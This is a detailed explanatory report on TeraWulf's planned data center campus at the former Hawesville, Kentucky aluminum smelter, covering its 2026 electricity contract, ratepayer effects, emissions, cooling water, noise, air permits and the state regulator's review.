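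However, Century did not have to sell Hawesville to build in Oklahoma. Gary told analysts that cash from Century's other operations should be "more than sufficient" to cover its financing needs for the new smelter. The Oklahoma plant is not due until the end of the decade, while Hawesville might have produced metal by 2027. Three years at full capacity would have yielded 750,000 tonnes, though Hawesville's record makes a lower figure more likely.

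Century's forecast for American aluminum production had also shrunk. In November 2025 Gary said production could triple by 2030, counting Century's planned smelter and one announced by a competitor, apparently EGA. The two companies then agreed to build a single plant together, and in February 2026 he said the plant would more than double production.

The new Oklahoma smelter also may not fully replace Hawesville's most specialized product, high-purity aluminum. The Department of Energy expects it to make about 20,000 tonnes a year of high-purity metal suitable for defense. Hawesville's four high-purity potlines had a total capacity of about 200,000 tonnes a year, although not all of their output went to military uses.

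The country lost useful smelting capacity, as the critics say, and a restart would probably have been profitable at early 2026 prices. But Century had left the plant idle through two years of much cheaper power, and no one had committed the money to reopen it. TeraWulf offered immediate cash and a share in a business that did not depend on the aluminum tariff.

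## How the campus will buy its electricity: the contract of March 2026

The campus will buy its electricity at market prices, as the smelter did after 2013. Kenergy, Big Rivers and TeraWulf's subsidiary Justified DataPower signed the electric service agreement on March 20, 2026, and the PSC approved it in August. TeraWulf attached the contract to its Energy Plan, but the public version omits the rates, so the dollar amounts have to come from the companies' estimates or from calculations based on them.

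### How the power reaches the campus

Big Rivers and Kenergy may not mark up the energy and capacity they supply to the campus from the MISO markets. Big Rivers will keep a separate MISO account for the campus so that the campus's costs don't mix with those of other customers. In slides for a June conference with PSC staff, TeraWulf described this as the same structure the PSC had approved for the aluminum smelters.

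The contract does not require Big Rivers to supply the campus from its own power plants. TeraWulf's Energy Plan goes further, stating that none of Big Rivers' generation will serve the data center. That should be true once the campus is operating, but perhaps not before. The market arrangement starts in the month after TeraWulf reports that construction is complete, or after the campus's demand passes 50 MW, whichever comes first. Until then, the site pays ordinary industrial rates, and some of its power could come from Big Rivers' usual supply.

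In February TeraWulf told residents that the campus "pays standard industrial electricity rates". Under the contract signed a month later, it pays those rates only during construction. After that, it pays special rates and is exempt from the surcharges that recover Big Rivers' fuel and environmental costs. The exemption seems fair, because the campus won't depend on Big Rivers' plants once it is operating.

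### Capacity and energy

MISO sells capacity for a planning year that begins on June 1, with a separate price for each season. By October 1, TeraWulf must forecast the campus's peak demand in each season of the next planning year. Big Rivers then calculates the campus's capacity obligation by adding allowances for transmission losses, MISO's required reserve and other MISO adjustments to that forecast.

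The campus pays for this capacity monthly, at the auction price for Zone 6, the part of MISO that includes Indiana and Big Rivers' territory. If the allowances added 10% to a peak of 482 MW, the obligation would be about 530 MW. A year of capacity would then cost $9.7 million at an illustrative price of $50 per megawatt-day, or $38.7 million at $200.

The campus buys energy a day ahead. By 6 a.m. Eastern time each day, TeraWulf must estimate how much the campus will use in each hour of the next day. The deadline is earlier around weekends and holidays. Big Rivers includes the estimate in its bid to MISO, and the campus pays the day-ahead price at its own pricing point. Any difference between the estimate and actual use settles at the real-time price. Suppose TeraWulf estimates 430 MWh for an hour when the day-ahead price is $50 per MWh, but the campus uses 440 MWh and the real-time price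 is $80 per MWh. The campus would pay $21,500 for the estimated 430 MWh and $800 for the extra 10 MWh.

TeraWulf can try to fix its price for longer. Big Rivers' *Response to Commission Staff’s Second Request for Information* (2026) states that the cooperative has no obligation to buy power ahead of time or otherwise limit the campus's exposure to the market unless TeraWulf asks. If TeraWulf does ask, Big Rivers must make reasonable efforts to find a bilateral contract, a direct purchase from a particular seller. TeraWulf can also bring its own deal if both cooperatives consent, and it pays all the costs either way.

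A long contract would protect the campus against a price increase like the one in 2022, but TeraWulf would overpay if market prices fell. At 90% of maximum load, each $10 per MWh difference in the average price changes the annual electricity bill by about $38 million.

TeraWulf may also install its own generation if Big Rivers consents and the parties amend the contract, which would require PSC approval. In June TeraWulf planned only 10 MW of temporary generation for two buildings, to run network rooms and building systems in emergencies. This is about 2% of the campus's maximum demand, so the computers could not run for long without the grid. TeraWulf now plans three buildings, so the planned generation may have increased.

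### Transmission charges and adders

The other main charges depend on "billing demand", which is 482 MW or the month's highest half-hour of demand, whichever is greater. The campus therefore pays for at least 482 MW every month, even if most of its computers are off.

TeraWulf expects to pay Big Rivers more than $10 million a year for transmission and an adder of more than $15 million a year. Kenergy's adder is more than $1 million a year, which brings the total to about $26 million. Dividing these amounts by 482,000 kW and 12 months gives about $2.59 per kilowatt-month for the Big Rivers adder, $1.73 for transmission and $0.17 for Kenergy's adder. The campus also pays Kenergy a fixed monthly customer charge and covers its share of the fee that the PSC collects from utilities.

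These charges start at the full 482 MW, although TeraWulf will still be bringing computers online. The schedule in the June slides starts in September 2027 and has the campus at full load by the end of that year. If TeraWulf keeps to this schedule, the campus will pay for unused capacity for only a few months.

Both adders increase after three years. The campus's transmission payment to Big Rivers should fall after the first year, because Big Rivers' transmission rate spreads the cost of its system over the load that uses it. Once the calculation includes the campus's 482 MW, the rate per kilowatt will be lower for everyone who uses the lines.

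### An estimate of the annual bill

TeraWulf has not published an expected power bill, but two of its tax estimates each imply electricity purchases of about $233 million a year. It expects a 3% school tax on electricity to raise about $7 million a year and the 6% state sales tax to raise about $14 million. The June slides put the sales tax at $14.5 million, which implies purchases of about $242 million.

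The sample invoice in the contract uses a load factor of 90%. At that level the campus would use 482 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.9, or about 3.8 million MWh a year, and $233 million would be about $61 per MWh. The table divides this derived total among the main charges, on the assumption that the taxes apply to the whole bill.

| Charge | Derived annual cost | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and capacity from MISO | $207 million | $55 |
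| Big Rivers adder | $15 million | $4 |
| Transmission | $10 million | $3 |
| Kenergy adder | $1 million | $0.30 |
| **Total** | **$233 million** | **$61** |

If the taxes applied only to the energy and capacity, the bill would be about $259 million, or $68 per MWh. TeraWulf's assumptions about market prices could also be wrong. Still, about nine-tenths of the bill depends on the market, and the cooperatives' adders are a small part of it.

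### Power plants and emissions

Power from all the generators on the MISO grid mixes in the same lines, so no particular plant will supply the campus. The plants that produce more to meet its demand will mostly burn gas and coal, because wind, solar and nuclear plants usually produce as much as they can already. Crowded transmission lines also limit how much power can come from far away, and coal and gas generate most of Kentucky's electricity.

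An efficient gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, and a coal plant about 1 tonne. Generating 3.8 million MWh a year would therefore emit between 1.5 million and 3.8 million tonnes. Annual emissions should fall over time if developers build new wind and solar farms to meet the demand. The smelter used slightly more than 3.8 million MWh in 2013, so the campus will bring back demand that the grid used to serve. Compared with the idle site, though, nearly all the emissions are additional.

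Rising demand may also keep old plants open. Federal emergency orders have prevented the closure of the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, according to RTO Insider's *Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO)* (2026). Another order covers F.B. Culley Unit 2 in southwestern Indiana. In February CenterPoint Energy (2026) asked the Department of Energy to let that order expire because the unit was inefficient and increasingly unreliable. Plants like these could be among those that run more when the campus opens, though the campus didn't cause the orders, which came well before it needed any power.

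The contract does not require any of the campus's power to be low-carbon. TeraWulf could buy such power through a bilateral contract, at its own expense.

### Security against unpaid bills

Big Rivers has to pay MISO for the campus's power whether or not the campus pays its bills. The contract therefore requires collateral, such as an irrevocable letter of credit from a bank. For capacity, TeraWulf must either pay for the whole planning year in advance or post collateral for the full amount. It has 45 days to do so after Big Rivers reports the cost.

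For the rest of the bill, the collateral must equal twice the highest monthly bill that Big Rivers expects in the planning year. The derived bill averages about $19 million a month, so this collateral might be around $40 million. An expensive month would increase it, but capacity doesn't count because it has its own security.

Two months of bills roughly covers an ordinary failure to pay. Power the campus uses on January 1 appears on a bill due February 20. If TeraWulf misses that date, Kenergy can give ten days' notice and cut off service on March 2. By then, about 61 days of use would be unpaid.

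The collateral would be too small if prices rose suddenly. At $1,000 per MWh, 482 MW costs $11.6 million a day. Under the contract's emergency billing terms, once unpaid bills exceed the required collateral, Big Rivers invoices the excess every day and the campus must pay by the next business day, even if it disputes the amount. If the campus doesn't pay, Kenergy can disconnect it without further notice. Big Rivers could still be exposed over a holiday weekend, since four days at that price would cost more than $46 million.

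Big Rivers recalculates the monthly collateral at least twice a year and can also do so at the start of any quarter. The required amount changes if the new figure differs by more than 10%, and TeraWulf then has 45 days to post the difference. In June, staff of the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2026) asked whether Big Rivers had considered a trigger tied to rapid price increases instead of set dates. Such a trigger would help, but because TeraWulf would have 45 days to respond, daily billing would still be the main protection in a short crisis.

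Staff also asked who guarantees these obligations. The contract binds Justified DataPower LLC and includes no guarantee from its parent company, TeraWulf Inc. If the subsidiary ran out of money, the cooperatives would rely mainly on the collateral, so the financial strength of the bank or insurer backing it matters more than TeraWulf's.

### Reduced demand, early exit and default

The campus must pay for 482 MW through at least the sixth year of operation, which protects the cooperatives if the campus uses much less power than planned. If it used half the expected energy, it would still owe fixed charges of $26 million a year, or about $14 per MWh instead of $7.

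After the sixth year, TeraWulf can lower the maximum contract demand by giving notice at least 18 months before the planning year in which the change takes effect. If the market arrangement begins in late 2027, the earliest reduction would be in June 2035. The contract sets no lower limit on demand. TeraWulf presumably wouldn't need the PSC's approval, because it would be using an existing right rather than amending the contract.

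The Big Rivers adder, charged per kilowatt, rises with each 48.2 MW drop in contract demand. To keep collecting $15 million at half the demand, Big Rivers would have to charge about $5.19 per kilowatt-month, double the initial rate. The actual rates are confidential, so it is unclear how much revenue the higher adder would preserve. Transmission payments would fall roughly in proportion to demand, but Big Rivers could sell the unused transmission capacity.

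The contract's initial term is 15 years, while Anthropic's lease is for 20. If operations begin in late 2027, the initial term would end in late 2042, about five years before the lease. The contract then renews for five years at a time unless a party gives at least two years' notice. If the contract ended, Kenergy would still have a legal duty to serve the campus, so TeraWulf probably wouldn't lose its supply. Its main risk is having to accept worse terms.

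A closure or default before 2042 would be more serious for the cooperatives. If the campus defaults, the cooperatives can end the contract on ten days' notice, draw on the collateral and recover their direct losses. But the contract has no termination charge and excludes damages for lost profits. The adders are almost entirely profit because the campus pays the cost of its power separately, so a court might not award them for the remaining years. Ten years of fixed charges at today's estimates would be $260 million, far more than the collateral.

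Wisconsin's regulators have required more in this respect. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin also set a 15-year minimum initial term for very large customers of the utility We Energies. In a separate case about one data center's contract, the commission strengthened the charge for leaving early, WisPolitics reported.

A termination charge matters most when a utility builds power plants for a customer. Big Rivers is not building any for the campus, and TeraWulf is paying for the Big Rivers transmission upgrades. This is the biggest difference from the original smelter arrangement, which left other customers paying for plants they no longer needed. If the campus left, other customers would lose the benefit of its payments but wouldn't have to cover its costs. They would notice the loss most if the cooperatives had come to rely on the money to keep rates down. TeraWulf expects Kenergy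 to use its adder to put off rate increases.

If MISO stops offering the services the campus needs, or new laws raise the cooperatives' costs, the parties must negotiate new terms in good faith. The contract has no fallback if they disagree, which is another weak point. Such changes in the market or the law are quite possible. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered MISO in June to justify some of its rules, and OMS's *FERC Show Cause Order to MISO* (2026) lists connection standards for large loads among the topics that state regulators planned to discuss.

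### How the payments could lower other bills

Big Rivers shares surplus income with its members through the Member Rate Stability Mechanism. The amount it shares depends on its times interest earned ratio (TIER), which is a utility's margin plus its interest costs, divided by its interest costs. (A cooperative's margin is what a company would call profit.) The PSC allows Big Rivers a TIER of 1.30, which means a margin equal to 30% of its interest costs. Of any margin above that, 60% pays down the regulatory assets left from the loss of the smelters, and 40% becomes credits on customers' bills.

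According to TeraWulf's June slides, Big Rivers had a margin of $20 million in 2025 before credits and needed $11.7 million to reach 1.30, which left an excess of $8.3 million. The table adds $25 million a year from the campus, the sum of the Big Rivers adder and the first year's transmission payment. It assumes that serving the campus adds no other costs and that the threshold stays at $11.7 million.

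| Case | Margin without the campus | Payments from the campus | Excess over $11.7 million | Repays regulatory assets (60%) | Bill credits (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $20 million | None | $8.3 million | $5.0 million | $3.3 million |
| Same margin, with the campus | $20 million | $25 million | $33.3 million | $20.0 million | $13.3 million |
| A weaker year, with the campus | $5 million | $25 million | $18.3 million | $11.0 million | $7.3 million |

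At the 2025 margin, the campus would add $10 million a year in bill credits. An equal split among about 118,000 retail customers would give each $85 a year, or $7 a month. A typical household should expect less, because large industrial customers use far more power and would probably receive bigger credits. If the campus's transmission payments eventually added nothing to Big Rivers' margin, the $15 million adder would still fund $6 million in credits, or about $51 per customer.

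The additional $15 million a year for regulatory assets would also help customers, though less visibly, by reducing the $181.4 million balance they would otherwise have to pay.

None of these amounts is guaranteed. In a bad year for Big Rivers, the campus's payments would first go toward reaching the threshold, as in the table's last row. Customers would still be better off than without the campus, but their credit might be no larger than the previous year's.

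The campus cannot receive these credits. As a member of Kenergy, however, it falls under the rules for patronage capital, the surplus that a cooperative assigns to its members and may later pay out. Some of Kenergy's adder might therefore return to TeraWulf.

### Whether other customers could still pay more

TeraWulf said residents would pay none of the cost of powering the data center, according to WEKU (2026), a Kentucky public radio station. But Gary Elder, a retired smelter worker from Lewisport, told the PSC that his electricity bills were already high and he worried that data centers would raise them further (Niemeyer, 2026, *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County*).

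TeraWulf is right about the direct costs. The campus pays for its own energy, capacity, transmission and upgrades. A broad clause in the contract also makes the campus responsible for any other charge the cooperatives incur by serving it, including penalties if its demand pushes Big Rivers' total load above Big Rivers' generation.

The indirect costs are harder to assign. According to Niemeyer, an attorney with an environmental legal group warned that ratepayers could end up paying regional transmission costs incurred to serve the data center. MISO plans large lines that benefit many utilities and spreads their cost across the region. The contract requires the campus to pay MISO's charges for these lines, known as Schedules 26 and 26A, and its broad clause repeats that the campus must cover the costs of MISO transmission projects.

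This only partly answers the objection. The campus will pay the share that MISO bills for its own use. If growing demand from many data centers leads MISO to build more lines, every other customer's share will also rise, and the contract gives Big Rivers no clear way to recover that increase from TeraWulf. The effect of this campus alone is probably small, because it uses lines that already exist. The attorney's concern is stronger for data centers across the whole region.

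New demand can also raise market prices. MISO accepts the cheapest offers first, so another 482 MW may require it to accept more expensive ones, and all buyers then pay the higher price. Staff of the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2026) asked in May what could cause existing customers to pay more for transmission or capacity. In June they asked whether the campus was big enough to affect Zone 6 capacity prices, and whether a demand charge could offset any increase.

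The attorney general had asked Big Rivers for a marginal cost study, which estimates what it costs to serve one more customer. Big Rivers replied that the result would be $0, since the campus pays for everything. The cooperative had instead used past prices and forecasts to model seven possible invoices for TeraWulf. Those models are useful for setting collateral, but they treat market prices as given, so they can't measure how much the campus might raise them.

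Higher market prices would probably cost Big Rivers' own members much less than they gain from the contract. The cooperative has its own power plants, so it also earns more from selling their output when prices rise. Members lose only on the power and capacity that Big Rivers must buy beyond what it produces. If it had to buy 100 MW of capacity, a price increase of $10 per megawatt-day would cost $365,000 a year. The price would have to rise by about $685 per megawatt-day to cancel out the $25 million a year from the campus.

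Customers of other utilities would get no such compensation. MISO's summer peak is around 120,000 MW, so the campus adds about 0.4%, and the effect on most bills should be slight. It could be larger in Zone 6 or in a year when capacity is scarce. Energy Central (2026) reported that MISO had enough capacity for the planning year beginning in June 2026, but the campus won't reach full load until at least the end of 2027, and other data centers will have opened by then.

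### Who loses power first in an emergency

TeraWulf states in its Energy Plan that in an emergency the data center "must shed load before any Rural load is curtailed". Rural load includes homes and small businesses. WEKU also reported that a grid emergency would require TeraWulf to cut its use, and Big Rivers told the attorney general that the campus would be asked first to cut back.

Section 2.12 of the contract is weaker than these descriptions. In an Energy Emergency Alert Level 3, the most serious kind, a grid operator is cutting off customers or is about to. The campus "may be curtailed before any other load" during such an alert, except for customers on interruptible rates, who pay less for power because they have agreed to accept cuts. Big Rivers must cut those customers before the campus wherever that would help.

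Because the contract uses the word "may", the cooperatives can cut the campus's power before homes lose theirs, but they don't have to. They have this right only at Level 3. Big Rivers can also reduce any customer's load to fix local voltage problems or protect the system. In those cases, the contract places the campus after interruptible customers in the order of cuts but sets no order between the campus and homes.

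In practice, Big Rivers would have good reasons to cut the campus first. Its operators could reduce a single large load faster than they could disconnect thousands of homes, and the cooperative belongs to the people in those homes. The contract gives TeraWulf no right to refuse. A cut would seriously disrupt the campus, since 10 MW of backup generation can't keep its computers running. A firm "shall" in section 2.12 would have given residents the protection that TeraWulf described.

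In 2014 Century, Kenergy and Big Rivers signed a separate Load Curtailment Agreement for the smelter. TeraWulf must take over that agreement or sign a similar one before the power contract takes effect, unless the parties waive that condition.

The campus could also voluntarily use less electricity when power is scarce, in return for payment through MISO's demand response programs. Big Rivers has the first right to manage the campus's participation for a percentage of the proceeds. If Big Rivers declines, TeraWulf can hire someone else.

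Large numbers of computer power supplies can distort the smooth alternating current on the grid, which can damage or disrupt other customers' machines. The contract also requires the campus to keep this distortion within an industry standard. If the campus causes a problem and TeraWulf doesn't fix it, the cooperatives can make the repairs and charge TeraWulf for them.

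## Demolition and construction in 2026: water, noise and air

TeraWulf was tearing down the smelter while the PSC was still reviewing the power contract. Boling reported that site preparation had begun by early February, and in August ERM described the demolition as still under way. Route Fifty's *A data center developer says it is committing* (2026) reports that Hancock County residents told the PSC they had strong concerns about the local environmental effects. WEKU reported that Governor Beshear's August order also requires data centers to protect air and water quality.

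### Clearing the smelter

Kerri Langlais of TeraWulf told Boling that the work would include removing the smelter's stack and "full environmental remediation". The company's Energy Plan lists participation in Kentucky's brownfield program and a property management plan, which is a more modest commitment. The program protects a buyer who didn't cause the pollution from liability for cleanup, if the buyer investigates the property and follows a state-approved plan to keep people from being exposed. Such a plan can leave contaminated soil in place under pavement or a building. TeraWulf may still intend to remove all of the soil, but joining the program doesn't require it to.

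The public can't see how much contamination remains. TeraWulf commissioned a Phase I assessment, which covers a property's records and a site inspection, and a Phase II assessment, which normally tests soil and groundwater. TeraWulf (2026) submitted both to the PSC under seal on August 18, along with unsealed studies of endangered species, cultural resources and wetlands. After Tongate's *20 Year Lease Signed for TeraWulf Data Center in Hawesville* reported the Anthropic deal in July, a reader asked in the comments how to get the environmental impact study. TeraWulf has no single study of that kind, and the two sealed assessments are the most likely to cover the cyanide and metals that the EPA found decades ago.

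Demolition can also spread old dust. Smelter dust often contains fluoride, and used pot linings contain cyanide. TeraWulf reported in its Energy Plan that it had voluntarily set up air monitoring to protect workers and neighbors during demolition. The plan includes no readings and doesn't name the pollutants, so it doesn't show whether dust has left the site.

TeraWulf has two of the permits it needs for construction. One requires erosion controls and covers stormwater, which can carry mud and pollutants off a building site. The other allows construction in the Ohio River floodplain.

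### The buildings, the contractor and the schedule

In June TeraWulf planned two data center buildings. By August it planned three, which ERM labels CB1, CB2 and CB3. CB1 and CB2 will have chillers on their roofs, while CB3 will have them at ground level. TeraWulf may have added the third building to fit the extra computing in Anthropic's July lease, or it may have divided the computers among smaller buildings.

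In March, Fluor (2026) announced a limited notice to proceed with master planning and pre-construction services. Such a notice lets a contractor start early work before the two sides finish negotiating the main contract. The full engineering, procurement and construction (EPC) contract followed on November 4, according to Obando (2026), in *Fluor wins EPC contract on $4B Kentucky data center campus*. Under it, Fluor will design and construct the buildings and buy the equipment. The companies haven't disclosed the contract's value. The $4 billion in the headline is the top of TeraWulf's estimate for the whole campus.

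Fluor gave the most recent progress report in a November announcement, which said only that early construction work had begun. According to TeraWulf's June slides, the first computers are scheduled to draw power in September 2027, ten months after that announcement. That is a short time to finish a building for more than 100 MW of computers, even with planning since March.

The date for full capacity seems to have slipped slightly, from the end of 2027 in the June slides to early 2028 in July, when TeraWulf told Tongate that the schedule was unchanged.

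### How the cooling works

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. TeraWulf explained how it will remove this heat in sworn answers that Big Rivers filed with the PSC in June. Each building will have several closed loops of fluid, which pass heat to one another without mixing:

1. Treated water flows through the liquid-cooled equipment and absorbs its heat.
2. A heat exchanger passes the heat to a loop of chilled water, and the treated water returns to the computers.
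3. Chillers, which work like very large refrigerators, take the heat out of the chilled water.
4. Fans blow outdoor air across coils to carry the heat away, and the cooled fluid goes around again.

Many other data centers use cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water. Evaporating about 390 gallons removes the heat from one megawatt-hour of electricity. If the Hawesville campus used 3.8 million megawatt-hours a year and removed all the heat this way, it would evaporate about 1.5 billion gallons a year, or 4 million a day. TeraWulf says the smelter consumed 550,000 gallons a day.

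The closed loops save this water by heating air instead, but air holds little heat. If the air warmed by 10°C as it passed through the coolers, the fans would have to move about 40,000 cubic meters every second at full load. Fans alone also can't cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air, as evaporation can, so the chillers must work harder on hot days. Fans and chillers account for much of the 81 MW that the power contract allows beyond the computers' use. They will also make most of the campus's everyday noise.

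The loops in each building hold about 1.39 million gallons. Three such buildings would hold 4.2 million gallons, less than eight days of the smelter's water use. TeraWulf plans to take 400,000 to 600,000 gallons of the initial fill, apparently for each building, from wells on the site. Trucks will deliver the rest already mixed with propylene glycol, a food-grade antifreeze. At 5,000 gallons per truck, that would be roughly 160 to 200 loads per building.

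TeraWulf expects the coolant to last 10 to 15 years or longer, but its web page *our impact*, which covers all its campuses, gives 7 to 15 years. The company will eventually have to dispose of a large volume of used coolant.

A leak could happen sooner. Propylene glycol has low toxicity, but bacteria use up oxygen in water as they break it down, so a large spill could harm fish in a stream. When PSC staff asked for its plan for a coolant leak, TeraWulf described pressure sensors, valves that can isolate a leak, and emergency crews. As an example, it attached a procedure for refrigerant leaks at another facility, marked as a draft and "Not ready for deployment". Refrigerant is the fluid inside the chillers, so the procedure is little help in judging how TeraWulf would handle a spill from the much larger coolant loops.

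### What the water authorization is for

In February TeraWulf told residents that the campus would have "NO process water withdrawals" and that operations would take no water from the Ohio River and no municipal drinking water. Its August Energy Plan reported that the Kentucky Department for Environmental Protection had authorized a water withdrawal.

The wells explain most of the apparent contradiction, since they are neither the river nor the municipal supply. The authorization appears to cover the initial fill and a smaller annual use. During about 150 of the hottest hours each year, TeraWulf may mist the outdoor cooling equipment, because evaporating water helps remove heat. It estimates that the misting would use "less than 1-5%" of its permitted annual withdrawal.

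If TeraWulf uses the misting system, the February slide was therefore wrong, and so is the web page's promise of "no local water withdrawal", at least for Hawesville. Langlais was more careful in February, when she told Boling that the system needed an initial fill and that there would be "no routine withdrawal".

The Energy Plan gives the authorized volume only as no more than the smelter's old limit. If that limit matched the smelter's actual use, misting would take 2 million to 10 million gallons a year:

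| Use | Gallons |
|---|---|
| Smelter, per year | 200 million |
| Campus, initial fill of three buildings (well water and delivered coolant) | 4.2 million, once |
| Campus, misting per year | 2 million to 10 million |
| Campus, if it relied entirely on evaporation, per year | 1.5 billion |

Even the low estimate for misting is about 13,000 gallons an hour while the system runs. Kentucky generally requires a permit to withdraw more than 10,000 gallons in a day, so TeraWulf would need one for misting alone. The smelter's limit might have been higher than its actual use, in which case the misting figure would also be higher.

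TeraWulf's claim that the campus will use far less water than the smelter still seems sound. But the authorization appears to allow at least 20 times as much water as TeraWulf expects to use for misting. The company might not need a new approval if it changed its cooling design or ran the misters for many more hours. Public readings from a meter on the wells would let people check the company's forecast.

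One of the smelter's wells contained cyanide in 1985, so the quality of the well water may matter more than the quantity. Contaminants in the closed loops would stay inside the pipes, but misting would spray well water into the open air. TeraWulf didn't identify the wells it will use or include any test results in its answer to the PSC. Any recent groundwater results in the Phase II assessment are under seal. The wells may be clean now, or the water could be treated, but residents have no recent public data to check.

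### Predicted noise

In February TeraWulf promised a noise level of 55 dBA at the property line. A-weighted decibels (dBA) give less weight to low-pitched sounds, which people hear poorly. An increase of 10 dBA sounds roughly twice as loud.

TeraWulf compared 55 dBA to a household refrigerator, which its slide put at 50 to 55 dBA. Manufacturers generally rate most new refrigerators at about 35 to 45 dBA, so 55 dBA would sound about two to four times as loud. TeraWulf's scale put normal conversation at 60 dBA, which is a closer match.

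For a noise study that TeraWulf filed with the PSC on August 27, ERM used a computer model of the three buildings and their equipment to predict the noise at four nearby residential locations. The model calculates how sound weakens with distance, how air and ground absorb it, and how walls block or reflect it.

ERM found no state, county or local noise limit that applies to the campus, so it used a 1974 guideline from the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency. The guideline is a day-night average of 55 dBA, which counts noise between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. as 10 dB louder because people are more sensitive to it then. For a constant noise, the day-night average is about 6.4 dB higher than the actual level, so the guideline allows a constant 48.6 dBA. The last column of the table applies that conversion to ERM's predictions.

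| Location | Distance from nearest building | Predicted level | Day-night average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwire Plant Road, Hawesville | 5,700 feet | 45 dBA | 51.4 dBA |
| River Road, Hawesville | 4,400 feet | 46 dBA | 52.4 dBA |
| Humbolt Street, Indiana | 4,200 feet | 47 dBA | 53.4 dBA |
| 4th Street, Indiana | 3,200 feet | 49 dBA | 55.4 dBA |

ERM concluded that all four locations are within the guideline. At 4th Street, that conclusion depends on rounding, because a predicted 49 dBA could be anything from 48.5 to just under 49.5, and only the bottom of that range meets the 48.6 dBA guideline. Nobody would hear a difference that small, but the prediction leaves no margin for error at the nearest homes, which are in Indiana, outside the county whose officials have been dealing with TeraWulf.

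Noise should normally be somewhat lower than these predictions. ERM labels its results "normal operation", but according to its text, it modeled the emergency generators running at full load together with everything else, which should happen only rarely.

The consultants also checked low-frequency noise, such as the hum of fans and transformers, which A-weighted figures can understate. They used the dBC scale, which gives low sounds more weight, and predicted at most 67 dBC at any home. The American National Standards Institute recommends staying below 70 dBC.

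ERM didn't list a predicted level for the property line, so these results don't settle whether TeraWulf will keep the February promise. Sound from a compact source falls by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so 49 dBA at 3,200 feet from the nearest building would mean 55 dBA at about 1,600 feet. If the 750 acres were a square, its sides would be about 2,900 feet from the center. TeraWulf could therefore keep the promise with buildings near the middle, but a building close to the river would make that harder. The estimate is rough because the equipment is spread across large roofs and yards.

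The property-line promise is also weaker than the guideline, although both use 55, because a constant 55 dBA has a day-night average of 61.4 dBA. Meeting the promise wouldn't by itself show that the noise at nearby homes is acceptable, though few people may spend much time at the property line.

ERM's summary includes no measurements of existing noise around the site, so it is hard to tell how much the campus will change what residents hear. A steady 46 dBA could be easy to ignore beside a busy factory but obvious on a quiet night, and the smelter has been idle since 2022. The study also leaves out noise from demolition and construction. The PSC's August order required TeraWulf to file the study, but the order's published terms don't require measurements after the campus opens. There is no local noise limit either, so residents would have no legal maximum to cite in a complaint.

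### Generators and air quality

The campus won't release the fluoride and other fumes that come from smelting aluminum. Its main on-site source of exhaust will be emergency equipment, including backup generators and fire pumps. ERM expects the generators to run about once a month for testing, occasionally for maintenance, and otherwise only if the site loses all grid power.

TeraWulf's *2025 CSR Report*, which covers its social and environmental record, describes its computing sites as designed "without reliance on backup diesel generation". This doesn't rule out generators for other uses. The June plan for Hawesville fits the description even though it included 10 MW of generators, because they would not have run the computers.

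TeraWulf intends to apply for a Federally Enforceable State Operating Permit. This type of permit sets limits, often on running hours, that keep a site below the threshold for a major source of air pollution, which is 100 tons a year for most common pollutants. Running 10 MW of large new diesel generators for 500 hours, far longer than monthly testing would take, would release about 35 tons of nitrogen oxides if the generators just met the usual federal emissions standard.

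At that size, the generators alone would probably not need such limits. TeraWulf may now be planning more of them, or may want to be cautious. The permit application should give the number, fuel and size of the generators, which would allow a better estimate.

The company has also commissioned air modeling, which normally estimates how exhaust spreads and how much of it reaches people nearby. The modeling was unfinished when the Kentucky Public Service Commission (PSC) approved the power contract on August 21. The PSC ordered TeraWulf to file it within 30 days of completion but set no deadline for completion. As of September 20, the PSC's *View Post Case Referenced Correspondence* (2026), the public list of filings made after the decision, included the noise study and a supplemental Energy Plan but no air modeling.

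## Local opposition and the state's review, February to September 2026

TeraWulf announced its purchase of the smelter site on February 2, the day the sale closed. The land was already zoned for heavy industry, so Hancock County had no rezoning to vote on. The biggest public decision still to come was the PSC's ruling on the power contract. Residents therefore took most of their objections to the PSC, including some it had no power to act on.

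### The first public meeting

TeraWulf held its first public meeting on February 24 at Hancock County Elementary School. About 200 people came, or one in every 45 county residents. The company had advertised it in the local newspaper and on social media, and published a full page of questions and answers. Its presentation covered water, noise, electricity rates, jobs and taxes. Residents were still raising these issues in July.

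The next day TeraWulf met the county chamber of commerce and held a hiring event for about 60 people. On March 12 it introduced local contractors to Fluor. TeraWulf then had little contact with the public. In the timeline it later gave the state, the only entry between March 12 and July 28 is for answering journalists' questions. During those months the company signed the power contract, and the PSC did most of its review.

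### The contract reaches the PSC

Big Rivers filed the contract on April 14 and proposed that it take effect on May 14. On May 12, the Kentucky Public Service Commission (PSC) suspended it for up to five months, until October 13, to allow time for an investigation. Under the legal test in the PSC's *Electronic Tariff Filing of Big Rivers Electric Corporation* (2026), the order that opened the case, a utility may charge "fair, just and reasonable" rates and must provide adequate, efficient and reasonable service.

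Anyone who wanted to join the case as a party had until May 20, eight days later, to apply. Applicants had to show either that they had a special interest nobody in the case already represented or that they were likely to contribute useful facts. The PSC warned that buying electricity or having a general concern about rates would not be enough. No residents' group applied.

The attorney general's office, which represents consumers in utility cases, applied to join the case on May 14, and the PSC admitted it the next day. Kenergy and TeraWulf became parties on June 8. The attorney general's office was the only party that had not signed the contract.

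On May 27 TeraWulf asked for a decision within two months. In its motion, TeraWulf (2026) argued that it probably couldn't finance the data center economically until it had a final order that nobody could appeal, and that a delay could hold up full-scale construction. It also argued that the PSC had little new to examine because it had already approved the Big Rivers tariff behind the contract and similar market pricing for other large customers. According to TeraWulf, the attorney general's office supported a faster review.

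| Step | Original schedule | TeraWulf's request | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Rivers answers the first questions | June 11 | June 4 | June 11 |
| Big Rivers answers the second questions | July 9 | June 18 | June 29 |
| Last day to request a hearing or a decision on the written record | September 3 | June 30 | July 28 |
| Final order | By October 13 | July 27 | August 21 |

The PSC never granted TeraWulf's motion, but it shortened the schedule in June and again in July. It decided the case 25 days after TeraWulf's target date and 53 days before the suspension would have ended.

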